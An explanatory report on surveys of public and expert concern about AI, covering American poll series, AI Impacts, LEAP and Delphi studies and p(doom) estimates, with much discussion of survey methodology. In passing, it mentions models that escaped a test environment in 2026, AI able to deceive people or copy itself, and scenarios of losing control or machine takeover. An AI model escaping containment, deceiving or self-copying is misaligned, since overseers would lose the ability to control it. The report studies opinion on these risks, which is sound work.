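To find out whether worry about AI is growing, pollsters have to ask the same question of the same kind of sample several times. Few have done so for long, as Our World in Data points out, and most of the results come from the United States.

Three American series go back to 2023 or earlier. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives six rounds of a question about whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited or more concerned. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) covers surveys by Gallup and Bentley University on whether AI does more harm than good. YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) gives one round of a question about AI causing "the end of the human race on Earth". Quinnipiac's question about harm in everyday life is newer, but was repeated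 in late September 2026, after the summer's incidents and Coxon's resignation.

| Pollster | Answer counted | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 37% (November 2021), 38% (December 2022), 52% (August 2023), 51% (August 2024), 50% (June 2025), 52% (June 2026) |
| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 40% (2023), 31% (2025), 39% (2026) |
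| Quinnipiac University Poll | AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026), 53% (September 2026) |
| YouGov | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% (April 2023), 43% (November 2023), 36% (December 2024), 37% (March 2025), 43% (June 2025), 45% (April 2026) |

### General unease

Almost all of the rise in Pew's figure came within eight months. It was 38 percent in December 2022, about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 52 percent the following summer. By then many people had tried a chatbot, and the year's two public warnings had been in the news. The figure has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since. Pew's 2021 question included a short explanation of AI programs that later surveys left out, but the new wording gave nearly the same result a year later, so the change hardly matters. The share more excited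 than concerned has halved since 2021, from 18 to 9 percent.

Gallup's figure fell after 2023 and then recovered. Quinnipiac's rose by 11 points in the year to March 2026. YouGov also asks whether AI's effects on society will be positive or negative. The share answering "negative" rose from 34 percent in December 2024 to 47 percent in June 2025 (YouGov, 2025), and was 46 percent in April 2026. Pew's figure barely changed over the whole period.

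The difference may come from the questions. Pew asks people whether they are more worried or more excited about AI, while the other pollsters ask whether it does more harm than good. For example, a teacher who was already more worried than excited in 2023 might decide, after two more years of marking essays written by chatbots, that AI does more harm than good. She would then change her answer to Gallup but not to Pew.

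Pessimism about work grew over the same period. Pew found that 71 percent of adults expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over 20 years, up from 64 percent in 2024. Gallup asked about the next ten years and found a rise from 73 to 79 percent in one year, while Quinnipiac set no time limit and found a rise from 56 to 70 percent. Worry about jobs probably accounts for a good part of the general unease about AI. In its September poll, CBS News found that people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about other aspects of the technology.

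General unease seems to have levelled off during 2026. Quinnipiac's figure for everyday harm was 55 percent in March and 53 percent in September, a difference well within the margin of error. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is stronger evidence for the first half of the year, because it covers 1,241 people who answered the same questions twice. The share of all respondents expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country was 42 percent in February and March and 39 percent in June and July, which is not a significant change. Opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 49 to 61 percent between the same two surveys, so changes of opinion could show up in the panel's answers.

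Quinnipiac's steady figure is weak evidence about the effect of the summer's incidents. The models that escaped from a test environment did not affect most people's daily lives, so someone could find the news alarming and still give the same answer about everyday harm as in March.

### Fear of extinction

YouGov first asked about extinction caused by AI in April 2023, in a poll of 20,810 adults, and 46 percent were very or somewhat concerned. The question came just after a passage about fears of "profound risks to society and humanity", which could have influenced the answers. After some criticism, YouGov ran a second poll without that passage and let respondents say that extinction by AI was impossible. The result was again 46 percent.

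The figure then fell for a year and a half. By the end of 2024 it was 36 percent, according to MarketingProfs, a marketing publication. By April 2026 it had risen to 45 percent, back to where it started. Each of those two polls surveyed about 1,100 people, so chance could explain a difference of five or six points, but the nine-point rise is probably real. The share who are "very concerned" has hardly changed, from 19 percent in the first poll to 18 percent three years later.

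Fewer people now dismiss the danger, though. Between November 2023 and April 2026, the share who were not very or not at all concerned fell from 47 to 38 percent, while the share who were unsure rose from 11 to 18 percent. Among those who gave an opinion, the concerned share rose from 48 to 54 percent. Some people seem to have moved from confidence that AI won't end humanity to not knowing what to think, which the headline figure doesn't show.

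Concern had probably risen further by September 2026. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61 percent of liberals were concerned, up from 42 percent in 2023, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. Unless moderates became much less worried, the national figure must have been higher than in 2023. Quinnipiac's September figure of 73 percent does not show a jump from YouGov's April figure of 45 percent, however, because the two questions were worded so differently.

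Since late 2024, fear of extinction has risen along with general unease. It is much harder to tell whether the two also rose together when ChatGPT appeared, because YouGov first asked about extinction in April 2023. The Existential Risk Observatory did ask before and after, but the rise it found was barely larger than chance would produce. None of these series separates fear of losing control from fear of misuse.

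### Loss of control among other worries

The most detailed ranking of AI worries comes from Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning and psychology. *What's scaring people about AI*, by Travis M., reports a survey in which 403 Americans were shown explanations of 16 concerns in random order and rated each from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). The six highest-rated concerns were, in order, misinformation, scams and manipulation, authoritarian control, job losses, the concentration of power, and autonomous weapons.

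Of the two concerns that involve losing control, gradually handing over decisions to AI ranked seventh and superintelligence thirteenth. Participants were on average slightly more worried about the gradual loss of control, even though the explanation of superintelligence was far more frightening. They read that a superintelligent system going wrong could end all life on Earth, while the explanation of gradual loss mentioned advertisements and recommended videos.

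The averages below the top three were so close together that the exact ranks mean little. Superintelligence ranked reliably below misinformation, scams and authoritarian control, and reliably above the suffering of AI systems, which came last. Its average was still above 2 ("somewhat concerned"). The participants had signed up on a recruitment platform and were not a random sample of Americans. They took part in October 2025, before any frontier company had reported models breaking out of a test environment, so superintelligence might rank higher today. The list left out data centres and had no separate entry for hacking. A year later, far more of Ipsos's respondents considered hacking a high risk than considered extinction one.

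In YouGov's April 2026 poll, 57 percent were very concerned about a related issue, "a decline of human oversight in decision-making", while only 18 percent were very concerned about AI ending the human race. The poll covered 15 possible results of AI and showed each respondent ten of them. Only deepfakes, which are convincing fake videos or recordings, ranked above the decline of oversight, at 63 percent. Political propaganda (56 percent), surveillance states (52 percent) and the replacement of jobs (45 percent) ranked below it.

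A decline of human oversight is a much broader idea than loss of control in the strict sense. It would include an insurance company that lets a program reject claims without anyone checking them, even though the company could put a person back in charge at any time. Still, the 57 percent suggests that many people who think little about extinction dislike the idea of machines making decisions without people. A campaigner who wants to talk about superintelligence might reach them more easily by starting with that concern.

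In September, Quinnipiac asked whether people were more concerned about misuse of AI by people or about autonomous agents. Misuse was the greater concern for 52 percent and autonomous agents for 33 percent, while 12 percent gave no opinion and 2 percent volunteered that neither would happen. CBS News asked about each danger separately and also found more concern about misuse.

A forced choice doesn't show how strong each worry is. The 52 percent who chose misuse may include people who are terrified of autonomous agents and only slightly more afraid of terrorists. The two dangers also overlap, since a criminal might release an agent that acts in ways its owner never intended. The preference for misuse is unsurprising because most people have received a scam message, while superintelligence is still hypothetical. It is more surprising that a third of Americans already consider AI acting on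 its own the greater danger.

In the second YouGov poll of April 2023, AI ranked fifth among nine threats that people were concerned could end the human race, ahead of an act of God and an asteroid. Sixty-six percent were concerned about nuclear weapons, 66 percent about world war, 53 percent about pandemics and 52 percent about climate change.

### Who worries more

The differences between groups depend on whether the question is about extinction or about AI in general. The table shows the share of each group that was very or somewhat concerned in two polls from spring 2026.

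| Group | AI ending the human race (YouGov) | AI in general (Quinnipiac University Poll) |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 45% | 73% |
| Women | 46% | 87% |
| Democrats | 52% | 89% |
| Independents | 38% | 80% |
| Republicans | 48% | 78% |
| Younger adults | 43% (aged 18–29) | 78% (born 1997–2008) |
| Older adults | 44% (aged 65 and over) | 82% (born 1946–1964) |
| Household income under $50,000 | 49% | 79% |
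| Highest income group | 43% ($100,000 or more) | 76% (over $200,000) |

Some of these differences are too small to take seriously. Several groups in YouGov's sample had roughly 300 people each, which gives each group a margin of error of seven or eight points after weighting. A gap between two such groups has to be about ten points before it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Women are clearly more worried than men about AI in general. Clearer Thinking's study also found this, though the effect was small. Men and women hardly differ in how much they worry about extinction from AI.

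**Age.** YouGov's second poll in April 2023 found that 60 percent of adults under 30 were concerned about AI causing human extinction, compared with 30 percent of those aged 65 and over. Three years later, the gap had disappeared because concern had fallen among the young and risen among the old.

Over the same years, young adults became more negative about AI in other ways. Gallup found that the share of under-30s who think AI does more harm than good rose from 30 percent in 2023 to 47 percent in 2026, while the figure for all adults was almost the same in both years. Pew Research Center (2026) reports that 55 percent of under-30s are now more concerned than excited about AI, a majority for the first time. Annenberg found that 47 percent of young adults expect AI to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 30 percent of those over 65.

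This is the clearest case of general unease and fear of extinction moving in opposite directions. In 2023, 62 percent of young people were concerned about human extinction from any cause, so they may have been less worried about AI in particular than about the end of the world. Young people now have a more immediate reason to dislike AI. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 81 percent of the youngest adults expected it to reduce job opportunities, more than in any other generation.

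Surveys disagree most about how politics relates to concern. Clearer Thinking found no link between political views and overall concern in October 2025. In YouGov's April 2026 poll, Democrats and Republicans differed by four points in their concern about extinction, well within the margin of error. Independents were the least concerned, partly because 22 percent of them were unsure.

By September, the left was more worried than the right, but the size of the gap depended on the question. Sixty-one percent of liberals and 44 percent of conservatives worried about extinction. Politico's poll, according to The Blaze, grouped people by their 2024 vote and found that 72 percent on the left and 61 percent on the right saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. On each side, 17 percent thought it almost certain. The gap was largest on AI risks in general. YouGov's *Many Americans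 expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called these risks very serious. In the same month, however, CBS News found that views on AI did not closely follow party.

Part of the disagreement comes from whether pollsters divide people by ideology or by party. Liberals and conservatives are further apart than Democrats and Republicans, since both parties contain moderates. But YouGov's comparison with 2023 suggests that liberals' views did change. They may have come to distrust a technology that President Trump and the heads of large companies promote together. If so, opinion on extinction could divide further along party lines, as opinion on climate change has.

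**Income.** People in poorer households seem slightly more worried about extinction. In YouGov's poll, 22 percent of those with incomes under $50,000 were very concerned, compared with 15 percent of those with $100,000 or more, but chance could explain the difference. Richer and poorer Americans differ more in their enthusiasm for AI. Quinnipiac found that 52 percent of people in households with incomes above $200,000 were excited about it, compared with 29 percent of those with less than $50,000.

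People who use AI a lot are more optimistic about its effects. In Annenberg's summer survey, 54 percent of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 29 percent of heavy users. It is unclear whether using AI reassures people or whether those who dislike it avoid it.

The pattern was the reverse for extinction, at least in 2023. YouGov found that 63 percent of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37 percent of people who never used them. Many of those early users were probably young, and young people were more afraid of extinction anyway. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 50 percent of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31 percent of those who said they knew hardly anything. The more knowledgeable group was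 also far more likely to be excited about AI, and people who expect it to become very powerful have reason to be both excited and concerned.

None of these characteristics predicts an individual's worry well. Clearer Thinking's researchers tried to predict overall concern from 12 traits, including age, sex, education, income, politics and religion. Together, the traits explained 8 percent of the variation between people.

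### Other countries

Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey in 32 countries, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. Within the West, YouGov found people in English-speaking countries more negative about AI than western Europeans. In the same YouGov survey, people picked the three most likely causes of human extinction from a list, and only 9 to 16 percent in each country included AI or robots. Nuclear war was the most common choice in every country, at 53 to 65 percent.

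Worry appears to be growing in Britain, as it is in the United States. YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* in September 2026, after a week of warnings about the technology. Britons may be less worried than Americans about extinction. In 2024, Elsey and Moss and the Existential Risk Observatory asked almost the same open-ended question, and respondents mentioned AI less often in Britain (9 percent) than in the United States (15 percent). The gap is slightly larger than chance would explain, although the American sample was small.

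That comparison at least avoids translation. Elsewhere, a pollster has to translate words like "concerned", which in English can mean anything from mildly interested to alarmed. The usual German translation, *besorgt*, is closer to "worried", so a German who is merely paying attention might not choose it. A second translator can check the questionnaire by translating it back into English, but this catches mistakes more easily than differences in how strong the words are.

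People in different countries also answer surveys differently, whatever the subject. Researchers have found that Latin Americans agree with statements and choose the ends of a scale more often than Europeans do, while people in East Asia more often choose middle answers. These habits could make Brazilians look more excited about AI than Germans when they feel much the same. If a survey asks separately whether AI makes people excited and whether it makes them nervous, a habit of agreeing raises both figures, so the difference between the two is safer to compare across countries than either figure alone.

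Samples also differ. An online survey in a country where many people lack regular internet access reaches people who are more urban, educated and prosperous than average, and who may have more to gain from AI. In the United States, richer people and frequent AI users are more enthusiastic about it. If the same is true in India, an online poll there would overstate the country's enthusiasm.

Surveys are more reliable for comparing how people rank threats than for comparing how worried they are. A habit of agreeing has little effect when people must pick three items from a list, so YouGov's finding that Westerners consider nuclear war a much more likely cause of extinction than AI is fairly reliable. Changes within one country are also more reliable, because its language and answering habits stay much the same from year to year. A gap of a few points between two countries' levels of worry is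 much harder to interpret. Large regional differences in excitement about AI are more likely to be real, but they are poor evidence about fear of superintelligence, because people may look forward to what AI can do for them and still worry about whether anyone will be able to control it.

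## How AI researchers and forecasters express their concern

Pollsters usually ask the public how worried they are about AI, while surveys of specialists more often ask for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or something about as bad. People in the field call a person's estimate their p(doom), short for "probability of doom". These estimates cover almost the whole possible range. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the figure at 99 percent, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of today's AI, who considers it effectively zero.

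Two people can give the same p(doom) and mean different things. One may be thinking of extinction by 2035 and the other of a permanent loss of control at any time. The figure expresses how likely a person believes the outcome is, and nobody can calculate it from past cases the way an insurer calculates the risk of a house fire.

### Insiders' numbers

The best-known estimate of 2026 came from one person, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, who wrote in the week of Coxon's resignation that the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade was greater than 10 percent. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported this correctly, but the summary above the article attributed the estimate to several researchers and changed the deadline to "this decade", which would end about six years sooner. Coxon gave no number but wrote that the people building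 AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, a claim about colleagues' views that a survey could test.

Others spoke up in the following days and weeks. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, which would not necessarily mean extinction. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, then published interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10 percent or more and called that absurdly high.

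These statements show that some people who know the technology well, and who may have seen models the public hasn't, take the danger seriously. Someone who puts the chance at one in ten thousand has little reason to announce it, so the statements can't establish how many of their colleagues agree. Palisade acknowledges that its own series has this limitation, because it approached people through its contacts, those with something to say were more likely to accept, and members of safety teams are overrepresented. Finding out what researchers in general think requires asking people who did not volunteer.

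### One set of answers, three headlines

A survey of probabilities produces a long list of numbers, and the result depends on how one summarises it. Suppose eleven researchers give these answers, in percent:

0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 10, 15, 40, 90

The median, or middle answer, is 5 percent. The mean is the sum divided by the number of answers, 178/11, or about 16 percent. Five of the eleven answers, or 45 percent, are at least 10 percent. A newspaper could therefore report that the typical researcher sees a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, that researchers put the chance at 16 percent on average, or that nearly half of them think it is at least one in ten.

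The mean depends heavily on a few very high answers. If the most pessimistic researcher lowers their estimate from 90 to 20 percent, the mean falls below 10 percent and the other two figures stay the same. The median doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest answers are, but it can jump because people like round numbers and hardly anyone answers 7 percent. If one of the two researchers who said 5 percent changes their answer to 10, the median doubles, while the mean rises only from 16.2 to 16.6 percent.

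The third figure depends on its wording. Only three of the eleven researchers gave *more* than 10 percent, so counting only them lowers the figure from 45 to 27 percent. None of the three figures shows how far apart the answers are.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Its 2023 survey was the source of the widely repeated claim that AI researchers see a 5 percent chance of human extinction.

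For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published in 2022 at one of five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. In October 2023 they wrote to everyone they could find in this group and offered $50 for taking part. Of the 18,459 people with working email addresses, 2,778 (15 percent) responded. Each respondent was randomly assigned one of three versions of the question about extinction.

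| What respondents gave a probability for | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances" leading to human extinction, or to a disempowerment of humanity that is about as lasting and severe | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing the same | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances causing the same within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

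Between 41 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the version of the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction or disempowerment. (Grace and colleagues write "greater than 10%" in one passage, but their chart also counts answers of exactly 10 percent.) The popular claim was wrong because it mentioned only extinction.

In the second row of the table, the researchers who read about losing control of AI gave higher answers than those asked about AI catastrophe in general, by a margin larger than chance would easily produce. This is odd, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Presumably a catastrophe seems more likely when the question describes how it could happen.

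All respondents also assigned probabilities, adding up to 100 percent, to possible long-run effects of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Sixty-eight percent thought good outcomes more likely than bad, but nearly half of this group still put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 5 percent or more.

AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article about the survey, reports that 2,052 people responded, about 10 percent of those invited, and that 1,580 remained after the researchers removed people they had invited by mistake. On the first version of the question, the median doubled to 10 percent, while the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 percent.

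The invented answers above show how both can be true. Concern among researchers probably grew, but it did not double. In 2023 a little under half of the respondents to that version gave 10 percent or more, so a modest shift was enough to move the median from one popular round number to the next. Across all three versions in the new round, 51 percent gave at least 10 percent.

The AI Impacts survey results were more than 18 months old when they came out and did not reflect the incidents of summer 2026. The survey probably also underrepresented researchers at frontier companies, since those companies now publish less at the conferences it draws on.

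In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania objects to treating any single number as the view of the field. A quarter of respondents to the new round put the chance at 1 percent or less, and a quarter put it at 25 percent or more. Hanania argues that one can usually trust experts when they agree, but that these experts agree on nothing. Their disagreement is a good reason not to rely on the median as an estimate, but a weaker reason to worry less, because experts who can't agree whether the chance is 1 or 25 percent have not ruled out the higher figure.

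### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. LEAP is meant to follow the same people for three years, which makes it possible to see whether individual researchers change their minds. Surveys that draw a new sample each time can't show this. When the institute published its first results, the panel included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. Twenty of the industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or the chip maker Nvidia.

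Two other groups answer the same questions. One is 60 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most earned the title in earlier tournaments about world politics, and the rest on a public forecasting website. The other is about 1,400 members of the American public, whose answers the institute weights to match the population. Many had been especially engaged participants in earlier research, so they may take more care over such questions than most people would. The experts took some care over the first surveys, spending a median of 44 minutes on each and writing down their reasons.

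The ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, covered major risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes two questions that are easy to confuse because both concern disasters caused by AI.

One forecast was about an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62 percent chance, the median superforecaster 70 percent and the median member of the public 35 percent. Experts and superforecasters thought that if such an event occurs, there is a one-in-four chance it will come by 2031. They most often had in mind cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure such as power networks, and neither requires a superintelligence.

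The other question was about a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population (over 800 million people today) within five years. The institute asked for separate estimates for slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is still a capable assistant, and for rapid progress, in which it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work.

| Median expert's probability of an AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
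|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The experts therefore thought that rapid progress would make such a catastrophe about five times as likely by 2050 or 2100, and about twelve times as likely by 2030. Optimists and pessimists both reasoned that faster progress leaves less time for laws and institutions to adapt. They disagreed about whether a smaller disaster would come first and frighten governments into acting. In the rapid scenario, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15 percent, so they attributed about two thirds of that risk to AI.

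The 10 percent in this table is similar to the median in the latest AI Impacts survey only by coincidence, because the two questions cover different outcomes. LEAP's question covers a disease designed with AI that kills a billion people, even if humanity later recovers. A peaceful and permanent takeover by machines would fall under the AI Impacts question but not LEAP's, because nobody would have died.

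In the same wave, the institute asked when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Experts and superforecasters gave an even chance of this by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models. The institute did not count this order, because Anthropic had already released the models.

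### A vote share mistaken for a probability

Combining the experts' two estimates of catastrophe into one requires knowing how likely rapid progress is. The institute seemed to have published that figure in 2025, when it wrote in its first report that the average expert gave rapid progress by 2030 a 23 percent chance and slow progress a 28 percent chance.

The panelists had not given those probabilities. The 2025 question asked them what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in December 2030, when the institute plans to have members vote for the one that best matches the world. The vote is needed because no measurement can settle which of several broad scenarios has come true. A panelist who was certain that 23 out of 100 colleagues would pick rapid progress, and that most of the others would agree on something slower, would have answered "23 percent" while believing that rapid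 progress had almost no chance of winning the vote.

Election forecasts involve the same distinction. A candidate who is expected to receive 55 percent of the vote may have a 90 percent chance of winning. After readers pointed out the mistake, the institute corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23 percent of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Multiplying that 23 percent by the 10 percent in the table above would therefore produce a meaningless number.

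In the eighth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that, at some time before 2100, more than half of the panelists would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The median expert answered 80 percent, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Although the question refers to a future vote, the answer is a forecast of the result.

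### The Delphi study of 272 experts

In a LEAP wave, members forecast on their own, whereas participants in a Delphi study answer the same questions several times and see each other's answers and reasons between rounds. Delphi participants remain anonymous, so a junior researcher can contradict a famous one and nobody has to defend an earlier answer in public. The aim is to clear up misunderstandings so that only real disagreements remain.

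For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds, held in September, October and November 2025. In the first round, participants divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for each AI risk they knew about. In the second and third, they saw charts of everyone's answers with anonymous explanations, and could revise their own answers. About four fifths completed all three rounds.

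The study covered 24 risks over the five years to 2030. The experts estimated that 18 of them had at least a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm if organisations and governments carried on as they were. The highest estimate, 21.5 percent, was for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to deceive people or copy itself to other computers. Weapons and cyberattacks came next at 21 percent. The estimate for misalignment was about 17 percent, falling to 9 percent if governments and companies took sensible and affordable precautions.

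These numbers are much higher than LEAP's 1 percent for 2030, but the threshold for "catastrophic" is far lower here. It covers more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale harm to something like democracy or privacy. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it after a trial because some AI risks already cost more than that every year.

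LEAP's question about smaller disasters is a closer comparison. A 62 percent chance by 2050, with a quarter of it before 2031, implies roughly a 15 percent chance in the next few years of an event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion. That figure covers every kind of AI accident and attack, yet the Delphi experts gave a higher one for dangerous capabilities alone. Part of the gap may come from harms to democracy and rights, which LEAP left out, and from losses that add up gradually without any single event. But the Delphi participants also seem to have been more pessimistic.

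Saeri and colleagues suggest several reasons why the participants' estimates may be high. Some participants had nominated themselves, and people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. Each person also rated only risks in their area of expertise, so cybersecurity specialists judged cyberattacks. The participants had no track record as forecasters, and earlier research has found that specialists often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do. Seeing one another's answers doesn't correct for these problems if the other participants are worried too.

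### Which researchers respond

Self-selection can greatly distort a survey's results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the organisers of an event about AI risk at Harvard University asked their audience nearly the same question that AI Impacts had asked researchers. Before the event began, the audience, who had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, gave a mean answer of 50.5 percent, compared with 16.2 percent among the researchers.

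The AI Impacts surveys are much better protected against this problem, but critics suspect they have a milder version of it. Scientific American interviewed several of these critics for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, read the questions in 2023 and declined to answer because many seemed to be based on the assumption that the danger was real. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, ignored the invitation and pointed out that the survey left out the conferences where people in her field publish.

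Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replies at length in *FAQ*. She writes that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so most people could not have known that extinction would come up. Of those who answered at least one question, 95 percent reached the end. Among respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of machines smarter than people, the median was also 5 percent.

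The last point is the most persuasive. If worried activists had raised the result by taking the survey in large numbers, removing everyone with a strong interest in the subject should have lowered it. The reply is weaker for people like Dietterich, who looked at the questions and left, a group Grace estimates at about 15 percent of those who opened the survey. Even if all of them would have answered zero, the median would move only from the 50th percentile of the existing answers to about the 41st. The views of the large majority who never opened the survey remain unknown, and that majority was larger in the latest round.

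### Forecasts nobody can check

A researcher who gives a 10 percent chance of extinction by 2100 does not risk their credibility like a weather forecaster, who soon loses it if their forecasts are often wrong. Dietterich doubts that most survey respondents do any careful analysis, and AI Impacts did not require them to justify their numbers.

The accuracy of a catastrophe forecast is hard to measure, even when the forecaster is conscientious. A common method is to square the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. If there is no catastrophe, a forecast of 1 percent scores 0.0001 and one of 10 percent scores 0.01. Both scores are excellent, and one event can't show which forecaster judged the risk better. Rain forecasts can be compared over hundreds of days, but a forecast about this century has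 only one outcome, and a catastrophe might leave no survivors to score it.

Researchers' answers also change with the wording of a question, which suggests that many don't have a settled estimate. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would outperform people at every task and others when they could take over every occupation. The combined forecasts gave an even chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, although the two events are nearly the same. Grace and colleagues also mention a study in which college graduates saw examples of unlikely events, such as death by lightning, before estimating the risk from AI. Their estimates were almost a million times lower than those of people asked in the usual way.

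Grace doubts that the second effect applies to researchers, because someone who means one in a million would round it to 0 or 1 percent, not to 5. Grace concedes that the forecasts are unreliable but argues that every decision about regulating AI depends on a guess about the future, and that the guesses of many informed people are better than the unspoken guess of one official. Grace adds that the forecasts disprove the once common claim that nobody who works on AI is worried about it.

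When AI Impacts began, there was some reason to hope that researchers could forecast AI progress well. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which covers its first survey, cites evidence that political experts had predicted worse than crude extrapolation, but notes that progress in fields such as computer hardware had been remarkably regular. Researchers have since often expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. In 2023 they expected AI to need about 27 years to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. Three years later, the Los Angeles Times mentioned in passing that people were already using it to answer mathematical questions that had been open for decades. Estimates of AI's dangers made in 2023 or 2024 were therefore based on slower progress than has occurred, though this doesn't prove that they were wrong.

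To add accountability, LEAP includes questions about the next few months or years alongside its distant ones, so that readers can eventually see whose forecasts to trust. In the spring of 2026, for example, panelists predicted the longest software task that AI would complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median answers were between three and four hours. A new Anthropic model passed three hours before the survey closed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that following the same people over time may help separate real changes of mind from noise. However, accurate forecasts about next year are only indirect evidence of good judgement about 2100.

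### Worries that don't fit into a percentage

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object that asking for a probability, as the AI Impacts survey does, means deciding in advance which worry matters. In June and July 2024 they surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers around the world and asked them to write down the one thing about AI that worried them most. Only 3 percent named an existential risk. Another 4 percent wrote about alignment and control, 11 percent about malicious use and 9 percent about misinformation.

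They conclude that most researchers see AI as a normal technology and that public debate gives too much attention to extreme dangers. Their survey does show that existential risk is rarely a researcher's first worry. This doesn't contradict the AI Impacts results, because a researcher can put the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent and still worry more about other things. AI Impacts also asked about risks other than extinction, and in its 2023 survey, 86 percent of those asked thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern.

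O'Donovan and colleagues had more trouble than AI Impacts getting people to respond. They report a response rate of 7.6 percent, but that counts everyone who started the survey. The answers they analysed came from about 4 percent of the people they invited.

Some researchers refuse to put a number on the risk from AI. In November 2026, the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors put it between 60 and 80 percent, while others called it low and the evidence very weak. A third group answered that nobody knows enough to estimate it. A survey that asks only for probabilities can't record that answer, so its average represents only the researchers who are willing to guess.

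One way around this is to ask how plausible a danger seems. In an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the website Cybernews, 30 percent found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 33 percent found it somewhat plausible. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that only 8 percent found it not at all plausible. More people can answer such a question honestly, but "plausible" is as vague as "concerned", and something can be plausible without being likely.

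### Experts and the public on the same questions

Quinnipiac's finding that 73 percent of Americans were concerned about human survival can't be compared with the researchers' median of 5 or 10 percent, because the first figure is a share of people and the second is a probability. The two figures are therefore not evidence that the public is far more frightened than the experts. Only a few surveys have asked both groups the same question.

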